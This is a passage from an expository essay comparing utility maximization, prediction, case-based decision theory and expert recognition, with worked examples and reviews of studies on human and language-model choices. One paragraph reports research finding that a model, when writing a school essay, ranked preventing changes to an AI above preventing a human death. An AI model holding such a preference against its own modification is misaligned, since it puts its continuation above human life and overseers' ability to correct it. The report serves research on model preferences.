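u(a,c) = log p(a|c)

The softmax formula then returns the original probabilities:

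exp(u(a,c)) / Σ exp(u(a′,c)) = p(a|c) / Σ p(a′|c) = p(a|c)

The sums run over all available actions a′, and the last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. Conversely, anyone who chooses by softmax could equally be sampling from a prediction. The probabilities must be above zero because no finite utility gives a probability of zero.

So the two descriptions can conflict only when we require the same utilities u(a) to hold across contexts. Suppose Alice takes an apple over a banana 70% of the time, and a banana over a plum 70% of the time. The utilities in each pair then differ by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This puts the apple about 1.69 above the plum, so she should take it over the plum 84% of the time. If she does so only half the time, no single set of softmax utilities fits all three pairs.

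Leibo and colleagues expect a single set to fail, and they illustrate this in the 2024 paper with scotch. Someone might belong both to a group that forbids alcohol and to a whiskey club. All scotches are equally unacceptable by the first group's standards, while the club considers smoky ones better. They conclude that no utility scale can combine the two without reference to the context, and that people follow one set of standards in some settings and the other elsewhere.

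An economist could assign separate utilities to drinking smoky scotch at the club and drinking it in front of the abstainers. If every new setting needs a new utility, these numbers only record what the person did. But if a few features of the setting, such as who is watching, can predict choices in settings the economist has not yet studied, utility theory helps explain the person's choices.

### Combining habit and value

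People might also use both prediction and value. Let p(a) now be the probability of each action out of habit, and u(a) its expected utility. The person chooses new probabilities q(a), but pays a cost for departing from habit, equal to a positive number b times the KL divergence of q from p. The aim is to maximize

F(q) = Σ q(a) u(a) − b × KL(q‖p)

Developers set language models a goal of the same form when they combine a reward with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The solution is

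q\*(a) = p(a) exp(u(a)/b) / Z, where Z = Σ p(a) exp(u(a)/b)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the solution, take its logarithm and rearrange it to get u(a):

u(a) = b × [log q\*(a) − log p(a) + log Z]

If we substitute this into F, the log p(a) terms cancel, leaving

F(q) = b log Z − b × KL(q‖q\*)

The first term does not depend on q. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when q equals q\*, so F is highest at q\*.

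Suppose Alice takes the apple 70% of the time out of habit and the banana 30%. The apple has a utility of 0 and the banana has a utility of 1. Each fruit's weight in the table is p(a) exp(u(a)/b), and the probability that she chooses it is its share of the total weight.

| b | Weight of apple | Weight of banana | Probability of banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 54% |
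| 0.25 | 0.70 | 16.38 | 96% |

With b = 1, following habit gives F a value of 0.30. Always taking the banana gives −0.20, because the penalty for departing from habit is larger than the extra utility. Taking it 54% of the time gives 0.42. As b grows, Alice's choices approach pure habit, and as b approaches zero, she almost always takes the better fruit.

We can't tell from Alice's 54% how much of her choice comes from habit. With b still at 1, someone with no habit either way whose utility for the banana is only 0.15 higher than for the apple would also take the banana 54% of the time. A researcher could tell the two people apart by increasing the differences in utility. If both differences doubled, Alice would take the banana 76% of the time and the other person 57%.

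A network that only predicts can still imitate the formula. Let r be the sentence "Alice enjoyed her snack". By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given r is

p(a|c,r) = p(a|c) × p(r|a,c) / p(r|c)

Suppose the network has learned that r is 2.72 times as likely after a banana as after an apple. Adding r to the context then multiplies the odds of the banana by 2.72, which is exp(1), raising its probability from 30% to 54%. The network has no utility function, but it needs training text that records which snacks people enjoyed. Similarly, the manager's prompt leads to good decisions only if the corpus connects profit goals with actions that actually raised profits.

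### Do language models have one stable utility function?

Language models sample their answers from predicted probabilities. If one set of utilities nevertheless fits their choices, then consistent choices in people are not evidence against the idea that people also decide by prediction.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They fitted utilities to the answers, and the fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the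 networks' internal activity, so a predictor may represent value.

Wording can change such choices. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), models made decisions in which the same odds were described as gains or as losses. Pairs of answers differed in 7% of comparisons when the wording was the same and in 34% when it was different. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent.

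*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) later tested stability across contexts more directly. Five models compared 50 outcomes, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rate at which a model traded one outcome for another also varied, and for the median pair the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing a death in six of seven world regions, but it did so for none of the regions when it had no stated task or was writing a news article or Reddit post.

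One utility function therefore predicts broad choices, such as saving a life over receiving money, but not close ones. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) suggests one reason. Even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed fixed, seven models chose more inconsistently than random noise around a single ranking could explain. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted their choices better, as we might expect from networks trained on many authors who disagree. Some models, however, needed only one ranking for some tasks.

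More capable models may be more consistent. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on the tasks they chose. The more capable models had fewer preference cycles and stronger preferences. The models more often chose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. Developers often reward models for doing tedious work, so Wang and colleagues doubt that this preference came directly from training.

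A utility function may predict a model's choices without affecting its other behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to some of seven models' choices and correctly predicted 94% of the rest. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. Judges who could not see the promise preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome to the work done for a low-utility one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance.

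Other changes to the prompt did affect quality. Urging the models to try hard produced the better piece 77% of the time, and calling them "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so 61% of the time. The label's effect fits the appropriateness logic, in which a description of the actor changes what the actor does. But the promised outcome mattered in one case, when winning would fund something harmful. The models' work then beat work done with no promise only 41% of the time.

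## Case-based decision theory: choosing what worked in similar situations

Managers who follow precedent can still repeat the decisions that made money and avoid the ones that lost it. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) turned this idea into a formula in *Case-Based Decision Theory*. Like the pattern-completion model, their theory starts from memory and similarity. But it also assigns a utility to every remembered result, so it keeps the quantity that Leibo and colleagues want to remove.

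### Scoring an act by its record

A case consists of a problem q that someone faced, the act a that they chose, and the result r that followed. A person's memory is a set of such cases. When a new problem p comes up, the person gives each available act the score

U(a) = Σ s(p,q) × u(r)

and chooses the act with the highest score. The sum runs over the remembered cases in which someone chose a. The number u(r) is the utility of the result, and s(p,q) is the similarity of the old problem to the new one, from 0 to 1.

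Suppose Alice's roof leaks and she knows two builders. The invented numbers below describe their past work for her.

| Builder | Past job | Similarity to the leak | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Roof leak | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 |
| A | Garden wall | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 |
| B | Gutter | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | Chimney | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | Skylight | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 |

Builder A scores 4.1 and builder B scores 4.6, so Alice calls B. B leads partly because B has done more jobs. Gilboa and Schmeidler also have a version that removes this advantage by dividing each score by the total similarity of the act's cases. A then gets 4.1/1.1 = 3.7 and B gets 4.6/1.4 = 3.3, so Alice calls A. Neither version is clearly better. A longer record is a reason to trust someone, but if scores are summed, enough mediocre jobs will always outweigh one excellent job.

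### Choosing without states or probabilities

To choose a builder by expected utility, Alice would need to list the possible states of the world. Each state is a combination of all the facts that affect the repair, such as the cause of the leak, the weather, and whether either builder is ill or in debt. She would then need a probability for each state and a result for each builder in each state. *An Experiment on Case-Based Decision Making* (Grosskopf, Sarin and Watson, 2015) gives the example of a manager hiring a technician. A skilled candidate may turn out to be going through a painful divorce and come in late every day, and the more the manager thinks, the more such possibilities she finds.

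The case-based formula needs none of this. The manager can read references from earlier employers and ask how similar those jobs were to hers. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) explain in *Case-Based Optimization* that the cases can also be stories she has heard, or even imagined cases that express her beliefs about what would have happened.

A drawback of this simplicity is that each case in the basic theory counts toward only one act, so any two acts are compared on entirely separate histories. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1992) pointed out this difference from expected utility in an early version of *Case-Based Decision Theory*. If a hard frost cracked builder A's wall and would have cracked anyone's, the formula still counts the crack against A and not against B. Someone who reasoned about states would see that the frost damage is no evidence of which builder is better.

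### What the axioms require

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences fit expected utility, and the 1995 theorem does the same for the case-based formula. Contiggiani, Delbianco and Tohmé (2021), in *A Graph-based Similarity Function for CBDT*, restate its five axioms. They treat an act as a record with one entry for each past problem. The entry is the utility of the result if the person chose that act, and zero if they chose something else. In words, the axioms are roughly these:

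- **Comparability.** The person can compare two records exactly when both could come from one memory, in which only one act was chosen in each problem.
- **Monotonicity.** A record that is at least as good in every entry is at least as good overall.
- **Continuity.** Very small changes in results do not suddenly reverse a strict preference.
- **Separability.** If record x is at least as good as y, and z is at least as good as w, then x and z combined are at least as good as y and w combined.
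- **Similarity invariance.** The rate at which a good result in one past problem makes up for a bad result in another does not depend on what else is in memory.

If a person's preferences satisfy all five, some similarity function makes the formula fit them, and we can infer that function from the preferences. For example, if Alice gives a utility of 2 in an old roofing problem the same weight as a utility of 4 in an old gutter problem, then the roofing problem is twice as similar to the present one as the gutter problem is.

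The 1995 axioms take the utilities as given. *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory* (Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker, 2002) derives utility and similarity together from choices, and gives an example of where such axioms can fail. A candidate for public office has done well many times but has one conviction for embezzlement. Because the formula adds everything up, enough small good deeds must outweigh the crime. If the conviction counts for −1,000 and each good deed for 1, the 1,001st good deed makes the total positive. Many voters would reject the candidate however long the list became, and no similarity-weighted sum can describe their choice.

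Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, this theorem is about preferences, not the mental processes behind them, so a person could satisfy the axioms without ever recalling a case. Gilboa and Schmeidler accept this reading.

### Aspiration levels and satisficing

So far, a builder Alice has never tried scores zero, because there are no cases to add up. Zero is therefore the score that known builders have to beat. We can make the standard explicit by subtracting an aspiration level H from every utility:

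U(a) = Σ s(p,q) × [u(r) − H]

| Aspiration level | Builder A | Builder B | Untried builder | Alice calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 0 | B |
| 3.5 | 0.25 | −0.3 | 0 | A |
| 4 | −0.3 | −1.0 | 0 | someone new |

Raising H by 1 lowers B's score by 1.4 but A's by only 1.1, so A overtakes B once H passes about 1.7. If Alice used averages instead, raising H would lower both scores equally, so it would affect only whether she tried someone new.

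The economist Herbert Simon used the word satisficing for taking an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Case-based choosers satisfice without needing an extra rule. With H at 3.5, Alice keeps calling builder A as long as the results stay acceptable, even if a builder she hasn't tried does much better work. If H rises to 4, no builder she knows is good enough, so she tries someone new.

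When every option falls short of her aspiration level, Alice keeps switching between them. Suppose a town has two cafés, and every visit falls 1 point short of that level at the first and 2 points short at the second. Each visit adds to that café's total shortfall, and she always chooses the café with the smaller total. In the long run, she goes to the first café twice as often as the second, whereas someone who maximized utility would go only to the first.

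In their 1996 paper, Gilboa and Schmeidler let the aspiration level change as a person chooses repeatedly among the same options, each with random payoffs from a fixed distribution. The aspiration level drifts toward the best average result so far, but at increasingly rare moments it jumps above that average. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that, with probability 1, such a person will end up choosing the options with the highest expected utility almost all the time. Without the jumps, the person may settle on a mediocre option forever.

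With the jumps, someone who knows no probabilities and only compares past results with a moving standard can come to choose as if maximizing expected utility. But the result requires the same problem to repeat indefinitely, so it applies better to frequent choices, such as picking a café, than to rare ones, such as how to fix a leaking roof.

### Counting precedents without their results

Suppose Alice remembers which builder she called for each job but not how any job turned out. She can still add up the similarities for each builder's cases, which total 1.1 for A and 1.4 for B, or 44% and 56% of the combined total. If she chooses at random in these proportions, she calls B 56% of the time. This is choice by precedent, a very simple form of pattern completion. A friend who knew her history might give similar odds when predicting which builder she would call.

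The case-based formula can reproduce this almost exactly. If every result has a utility of 1, each score is the total similarity, but Alice always chooses the higher total instead of sampling. Similarly, Gilboa and Schmeidler note that if every experience of an act has positive utility, the act becomes more attractive the more often the person has chosen it, which looks like habit.

The two accounts differ when a past choice turns out badly. If builder A's roof repair had failed, with a utility of −5 instead of 5, A's score would drop from 4.1 to −4.9. The precedent shares would stay at 44% and 56%, because Alice still called A on that occasion. A language model given the whole story would probably react to the failure too, but it would do so because people in its training text seldom rehire a builder whose repair failed. In a village where everyone keeps calling the same family of builders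 however bad the work is, a good predictor would predict another call to that family, while the case-based formula would favor someone else.

The accounts also differ when people see a choice but not its result. Suppose Alice sees ten neighbors call builder C and never hears how the work went. The basic formula has no utilities to add, so C's score stays at zero. A predictor would assign a higher probability to someone on her street calling C. Researchers could test this by varying how often participants see an act chosen and, separately, how well it turns out.

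### Similar acts

The original theory gives every untried act the same score, which is not very believable. *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997) gives the example of a woman who is house-hunting and once owned a house in one of the neighborhoods she is considering. She has never lived in the house now for sale there, but her experience of the neighborhood surely affects what she thinks of it. The original theory would score that house the same as one in a neighborhood she has never seen.

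Their solution is to measure similarity between pairs, each made up of a problem and an act:

U(a) = Σ s((p,a),(q,b)) × u(r)

The sum now runs over all remembered cases, including those where the person chose a different act b. Suppose builder C trained with builder A. Calling C about the current leak has a similarity of 0.6 to calling A about the old leak, 0.1 to calling A about the wall, and 0 to calling B about any job. With the aspiration level at zero, C scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.1 × (−2) = 2.8, even though C has never worked for Alice.

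The decision maker has to compare problem-act pairs because the same act can mean different things in different problems. In one of Gilboa and Schmeidler's examples, driving on the left in New York may resemble driving on the right in London, since both go against the local rule. Leibo and colleagues would call this context dependence.

The axioms for this version compare a person's preferences across imagined histories. If she prefers act a to act b given one history, and also given a second, she must prefer a given the two combined. Under a more technical axiom, every possible ranking of any four acts must result from some history. Gilboa and Schmeidler admit that this excludes some people with sensible preferences. For example, a shareholder may always rank selling 200 shares between selling 100 and selling 300, whichever of those two she prefers.

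### Where the similarities come from

None of these versions explains why Alice gives the old leak a similarity of 0.9 and the gutter 0.5. The axioms only let an observer infer these numbers from her choices, just as economists infer utilities. To test the theory fairly, researchers have to set the similarities in advance, as they would set the context in a test of pattern completion.

Similarity between problems can be measured by counting shared features, following the psychologist Amos Tversky, or by measuring distance. Contiggiani and colleagues place each problem at a point in a space of features, where problems fewer steps apart are more similar. For someone choosing a smartphone, the features might be price, brand, memory and camera quality. When a product has a feature nobody has seen before, the space gains a dimension and the distances have to be recomputed, but someone still has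 to decide which features to include.

A learner can also adjust the similarities from experience. Pape and Kurtz (2013), in *Evaluating Case-based Decision Theory*, borrowed a formula from psychology in which similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

s(p,q) = exp(−d), where d = √Σ αᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the values of feature i in the two problems, and αᵢ is how much attention the learner gives that feature. If two objects differ only in color, coded as 0 or 1, and color has an attention weight of 1, their similarity is exp(−1), or 0.37. If the learner discovers that color doesn't matter and the weight falls to zero, the similarity rises to 1. In Pape and Kurtz's program, each success or failure shifts these weights a little.

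A language model takes this much further. In learning to predict text, it comes to treat some contexts alike because similar words follow them, without anyone listing the features. In the pattern-completion model, a similar kind of learned similarity also determines which memories Alice retrieves. But a network trained on text learns which situations lead people to *say and do* similar things, whereas Alice's similarities are meant to predict where the same act will have similar *results*. The two often agree, because people tend to act alike where acting alike works, but they differ in cases like the village with the bad builders.

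### Do people choose this way?

Pape and Kurtz compared their program with people in a standard psychology experiment. Participants see eight objects that differ in shape, color and size, and learn by trial and error which of two categories each object belongs to. The task has six versions, ranging from the easiest, where a single feature decides the category, to the hardest, where all three features matter. The program received the same objects and feedback. Its utility was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the aspiration level in both cases.

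Roughly the same versions were hard for the program as for people, and its error rates fell in a similar way over 25 blocks of 16 trials. The program fit one set of human data best with an aspiration level of 0.80 and another with 0.85, as if people aimed to be right 80 to 85% of the time. Matching human performance also required imperfect recall. With perfect recall, the program never made more than ten mistakes, and none after the first 16 trials, which is far better than people do. It fit the first data set best when each case had only a 70% chance of being recalled.

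Sums and averages fitted the mean human error rates about equally well. Pape and Kurtz preferred sums because, in a few runs, the averaging program got stuck putting every object in the same category and was wrong half the time, which did not look like human behavior. That is a reasonable argument, but a clear difference in fit would have been stronger evidence.

ALCOVE, an older neural network model, fitted people's responses better than the case-based program did. It stores examples and learns from its errors which category each belongs to and which features to attend to. Its mean squared error was 0.06 on the first data set and 0.10 on the second, compared with the program's 0.17 on both. ALCOVE had four adjustable settings and the program had three, which may account for some of the gap. We can't tell from this task whether people pursue value or predict labels, because the answer with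 the highest utility is always the correct label.

Grosskopf and colleagues used a task with varying profits, in which 133 students acted as monopolists in 30 unrelated markets. In each market, the students chose to produce 50, 100, 150 or 200 units after seeing four past scenarios, one for each production level. Each scenario showed the profit and five market conditions, such as wind or humidity. The conditions appeared only as squares, triangles and circles, so students could see whether conditions matched but not how much they differed. Only some students also saw the symbols for the current market.

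In one market, the four scenarios matched the current conditions on 3, 3, 1 and 1 of the five symbols, and their profits were 2,380, 3,880, 5,580 and 4,240. Multiplying each profit by its share of matching symbols gives 1,428, 2,328, 1,116 and 848. The second scenario scores highest, so the formula predicts that a student will produce 100 units, as in that scenario. A student who copied the most profitable scenario would produce 150.

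The formula predicted choices better than random guessing, which would be right one time in four, for 32 of the 33 students who saw the current conditions and got no feedback until the end. It predicted more than half the choices for 13 of them, while the rule of copying the choice with the highest profit did so for only 3. When students learned their profit after every market, the two rules did about equally well. Grosskopf and colleagues had suspected that immediate feedback would lead students to carry lessons from one market to the next, although the markets were unrelated.

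The design also helps compare the summing and averaging versions of the theory, because each production level appeared only once. With a single case, the similarity-weighted average equals that case's utility whenever the similarity isn't zero. The averaging version therefore makes nearly the same predictions as copying the highest profit, and the results with delayed feedback are evidence against the averaging version.

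But the experiment gives little evidence that students weighed profits by similarity. Another simple rule is to copy the scenario that matches best, using profit only to break ties and avoid losses. Grosskopf and colleagues found that this rule agrees with the formula in all but three of the 30 markets, so a student could have matched the formula in most markets while barely considering profit.

Bleichrodt, Filko and colleagues (2017), in *Making Case-Based Decision Theory Directly Observable*, measured similarity weights from participants' choices about real estate investments, without assuming a similarity formula. They then checked whether the weights were consistent across different sets of remembered cases. The choices agreed with the theory except for one violation of separability, the condition that allows the contributions of individual cases to be added together.

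Data from outside such tasks suggest that people do not always reason from cases. Pape and Kurtz describe a study by Gayer, Gilboa and Lieberman in which similarity to other homes explained rents better than general rules did, but rules explained sale prices better. The proposed reason is that buyers expect to resell, so they need a price they can justify to others, and a rule is easier to communicate than a set of memories. *Predicting human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma using case-based decision theory* (Guilfoos and Pape, 2016) found that the theory matched the rise and fall of cooperation better than an existing statistical model in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate.

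Most of these tests put people in situations where expected utility theory makes few predictions. *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (Radoc, Sugden and Turocy, 2018) instead used lotteries whose odds participants could work out. Participants saw past results of two lotteries and knew whether the payoffs were independent, tended to move together or tended to move in opposite directions. Someone who judged each lottery only by its own record, as in the frost example, would ignore that information. The researchers found no general sign that participants did this. But when the payoffs tended to move in opposite directions, the prices participants put on a lottery did not fit correct reasoning about probability, even though their stated judgments of the chances did. People may therefore reason differently when choosing than when judging odds.

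In the later experiment *Colour-coded decisions*, participants valued lottery tickets after watching live draws from a mechanical randomizer. Their valuations seemed to depend on color. The paper tentatively attributes this to the live draws and to participants knowing nothing about the payoffs beforehand. If that is right, people who lack better information may treat two gambles as similar because they look alike.

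## Fire commanders and bow makers: experts who choose by recognition

People in a lottery experiment have few past cases to draw on, but a senior fire officer may have fought hundreds of house fires. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews and equipment at a fire, for *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a study funded by the US Army. In most of their decisions, the officers considered only one option, although the researchers had expected them to save time by comparing just two.

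### How the officers decided

The officers had an average of 23 years' experience, and none had less than 12. In interviews that usually lasted about two hours, each officer described a challenging incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then built a timeline and went back over every point at which the officer could have acted differently. They collected 156 of these decision points from 32 incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. By their own estimates, the officers made 78% of the decisions in less than a minute.

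Klein and colleagues sorted the decisions by how the officers reached them. They counted a fire at an oil pumping station separately because the officers there had never dealt with anything like it.

| How the officer reached the decision | Pumping station | Other incidents | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized a typical situation | 10 | 114 | 79% |
| Remembered one particular incident | 0 | 3 | 2% |
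| Constructed a new option | 4 | 7 | 7% |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 | 12% |

The officers made 88% of the decisions without comparing options. When they did compare options, they usually considered only one or two factors. For example, one officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away. He chose a ladder instead of the remains of the staircase because the ladder was safer.

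The researchers had also expected officers to reason from particular past fires, as in case-based decision theory, but found only three examples. In one, an officer saw a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another billboard that had collapsed, and moved the crowd back. Officers' memories of most past fires had merged into a general idea of what a certain kind of fire is like, which Klein and colleagues call a prototype. This resembles what Leibo and colleagues call consolidation.

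Explicit rules also explained little, because a rule like "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" helps only someone who can tell when a roof is about to collapse. One officer judged the danger partly by how spongy a roof felt under his feet, but every roof can feel spongy to inexperienced firefighters.

### The recognition-primed decision model

From these interviews, Klein and colleagues developed the recognition-primed decision model. It has four steps:

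1. **Recognize the situation.** The officer matches what they see, the likely causes and their goals to a familiar type of incident. The match also tells them what to expect next.
2. **Take the first typical action that comes to mind.** Each type of incident brings to mind a series of actions, with the most typical one first.
3. **Imagine carrying it out.** The officer pictures the action in this particular place and looks for problems.
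4. **Act, adjust or reject.** If the action seems workable, the officer orders it. If not, they change it or return to step 3 with the next action.

In most of the decisions, officers recognized what to do and acted immediately, without the third step. They used it when something about the situation didn't fit.

In one incident, a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass was hanging from the supports of a road sign while two firefighters held on to her. The officer first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens at the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that it would endanger her and his crew. Fastening the harness from behind would strain her back. A second standard device, a rescue strap, had the same problems, and he could not think of a simple enough way to adapt it. Then he remembered the belts firefighters use to attach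 themselves to ladders, which fasten easily from behind, and ordered one. This took less than a minute, and he never compared two options.

The model mixes the two decision logics. The officer follows the appropriateness logic in recognizing the situation and taking the typical action, but uses the rationality logic's second question, what would follow from an option, when imagining the result. The officer satisfices, however, by asking that question about only one option at a time.

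Rescuers usually use the harness, but the officer rejected it because he predicted an injury and wanted to avoid one. Leibo and colleagues could treat this as two more completions, in which the network predicts what would happen to the woman and then predicts what a careful officer would do with that knowledge. This account needs no numerical utilities, but it still needs a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable results. That distinction is a crude form of value, and here it led the officer to reject the typical action.

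Expectations can also reveal that the first step went wrong. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire, but the water had little effect, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect didn't fit a normal house fire.

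### What the interviews can't show

The officers described their decisions from memory. Nineteen of the 32 incidents had happened within the previous year, but 11 were more than three years old. Even officers who remembered an incident well may have misreported how they decided. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't report accurately on their own mental processes.

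Klein and colleagues tried not to lead the officers toward the answer they gave. The interviewers first asked about calculations and comparisons, and looked for another explanation only when an officer could not describe any. When the interviewers suggested alternatives, officers still insisted that they had not considered them, which makes it less likely that the officers were trying to please the interviewers. But an officer would have given the same answer if his brain had compared two options too quickly for him to notice.

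The 88% figure also depends on what counts as a decision. When officers could not think of an alternative, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, or suggested something themselves. Few experts would stop to compare a good option with a foolish one, so counting these cases raises the share of decisions made without a comparison. The researchers' choice of difficult incidents probably lowered that share. They did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision the same way, and they presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for their model.

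### When experts can trust their intuition

Recognition can be fast and still be wrong. In 2009, Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to settle when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had mostly studied its successes. They agreed on two main conditions:

- The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen.
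- The person must have had enough practice to learn those cues, with quick and clear feedback.

Firefighting meets these conditions fairly well, and so does some nursing. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Picking stocks and forecasting politics years ahead do not meet the conditions, because the outcomes are close to unpredictable. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy whether or not the conditions are met.

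A new officer could learn to predict what older officers do just by watching them, without finding out whether the fires went out. Kahneman and Klein argue that to develop sound intuitions, people also need to learn how their own judgments turn out.

Accurate predictions are not enough either. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true. A learner rewarded only for accuracy would have had no reason to change this practice.

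In less regular environments, a simple imitation of an expert can do better than the expert. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, and on new cases the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician. People sometimes judge the same case differently on different days, while a formula gives the same answer every time.

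### Bows that work better than their makers can explain

A bow maker can also rely on what others have learned from results. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania, boys as young as three copy their elders and start making their own bows. More than 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and bow hunting provides most of the meat they eat, according to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021).

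Harris, Boyd and Wood (2021), in *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology*, tested how well the makers understood their bows. They interviewed 64 skilled makers aged 15 to 77 from five camps, asking how small changes in design would affect the arrow's speed or the noise of the shot. One question was about draw weight (the force needed to pull back the string) and another was about brace height (the distance between the string and the inside of the bow). The researchers then compared the answers with experimental and engineering results.

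The makers understood some of the mechanical trade-offs but missed others, including important ones. Older makers did not know significantly more than younger ones, and no individuals stood out as especially knowledgeable. Most explained their design choices with comments such as "it is the Hadza way" or said that the elders had taught them.

Leibo and colleagues conclude that bow makers follow something like the logic of appropriateness, doing what a master bow maker does. They grant that an observer could describe a craftsman *as if* he were solving an optimization problem, but they think the results would be mysterious if the makers were rational agents relying on an accurate understanding of how bows work.

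That goes too far, because a rational person who doesn't understand a bow has good reason to copy one that works. Suppose an untested change has a 10% chance of bringing in five more animals a year and a 90% chance of losing two. Its expected value is 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.3 animals a year, so someone maximizing expected value would keep the elders' design. The makers also understood part of the mechanics, and some, like the nurses, may have known more than they could put into words.

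The study also leaves open how the design became so good. Jacob Harris, quoted by ASU News, called the Hadza bow "an elegant solution to an exceptionally complex optimization problem". If living makers did not solve that problem, selection over many generations may have produced the solution. *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) supports this explanation with experimental evidence that technology can improve over generations without people understanding it better.

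An invented example shows what selection adds to imitation. Suppose three bow designs are equally common and bring in 10, 12 and 15 animals a year. If each apprentice copies a hunter at random, each design keeps about a third of the users on average. If apprentices instead copy hunters in proportion to their catch, the shares are 27%, 32% and 41% after one generation, and 89% of hunters use the best design after ten. The same kind of calculation was used to combine Alice's habits with her utilities.

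Nobody in this example needs to know why the third bow works better. But apprentices have to prefer successful hunters, or hunters with poor bows have to drop out before anyone copies them. Past results would then explain why the copied design is good, as with the managers' standard advice. Harris and colleagues interviewed living makers, so they could not observe whom earlier generations copied.

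### When there is no precedent

The pumping station fire came closest to a situation without a precedent. A huge oil tank had ruptured and caught fire in midwinter, with a wind chill of −40°F. Flames rose more than 50 feet, other tanks seemed ready to explode, and the site had no water. Fire chiefs from six small towns spent two days trying to work out what to do, then stopped fighting the fire for the third day so they could plan. One said that "our heads were like stone".

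The officers compared options or constructed new ones in 12 of their 22 decisions at the pumping station (55%), but in only 17 of 134 elsewhere (13%). This fits the theory of Leibo and colleagues, in which a network facing a novel problem may first predict a way of reasoning about it, and only then an action. But reasoning did not help the chiefs much, because they did not know what to expect from any of their options. They contained the fire after a week, largely because they brought in consultants who had dealt with fires of that size and immediately saw what to do.

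Evidence that people can choose well without a learned pattern would count against the prediction account, and this fire provides none. But one fire is weak evidence, especially since the cold and the lack of a clear commander would have hampered any method of deciding.

Officers coped better when only part of a situation was new. In another incident, a driver was unconscious in a wrecked car whose doors would not open, and firefighters were shouting for the standard hydraulic tool for prying metal apart. The officer noticed that the roof supports had broken. He imagined pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out, mentally went through the plan again, then carried it out successfully. He had once discussed lifting a victim out this way, so the idea was not completely new, but imagining the result let him depart from the usual procedure.

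Custom can also limit which options an expert imagines. At the overpass, the ladder belt was too big for the woman, and she slipped through it into the arms of firefighters on a ladder below. The officer later realized he could have secured her with a rope. Firefighters no longer thought of ropes as a main rescue tool, and the idea had not occurred to him.

The Hadza makers answered questions about familiar bows, so their answers do not show how well they would adapt to new conditions. Researchers could give them an unfamiliar wood and see which parts of the design they changed. Makers who understood a trade-off should be able to adjust for it in their first few bows. Where they only followed custom, they would probably need much more trial and error, or someone else's successful bow to copy.

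## Mice, dopamine and habit: does the brain compute value?

Fire officers can't report a comparison their brains make too quickly to notice, but recordings from nerve cells might reveal it. The best-known recordings suggest that the brain registers how much better or worse things turn out than it predicted. That seems to require a measure of what is good, which the theory of Leibo and colleagues leaves out.

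### Reward prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical that some nerve cells release to influence others. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, explained the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys with a formula from reinforcement learning:

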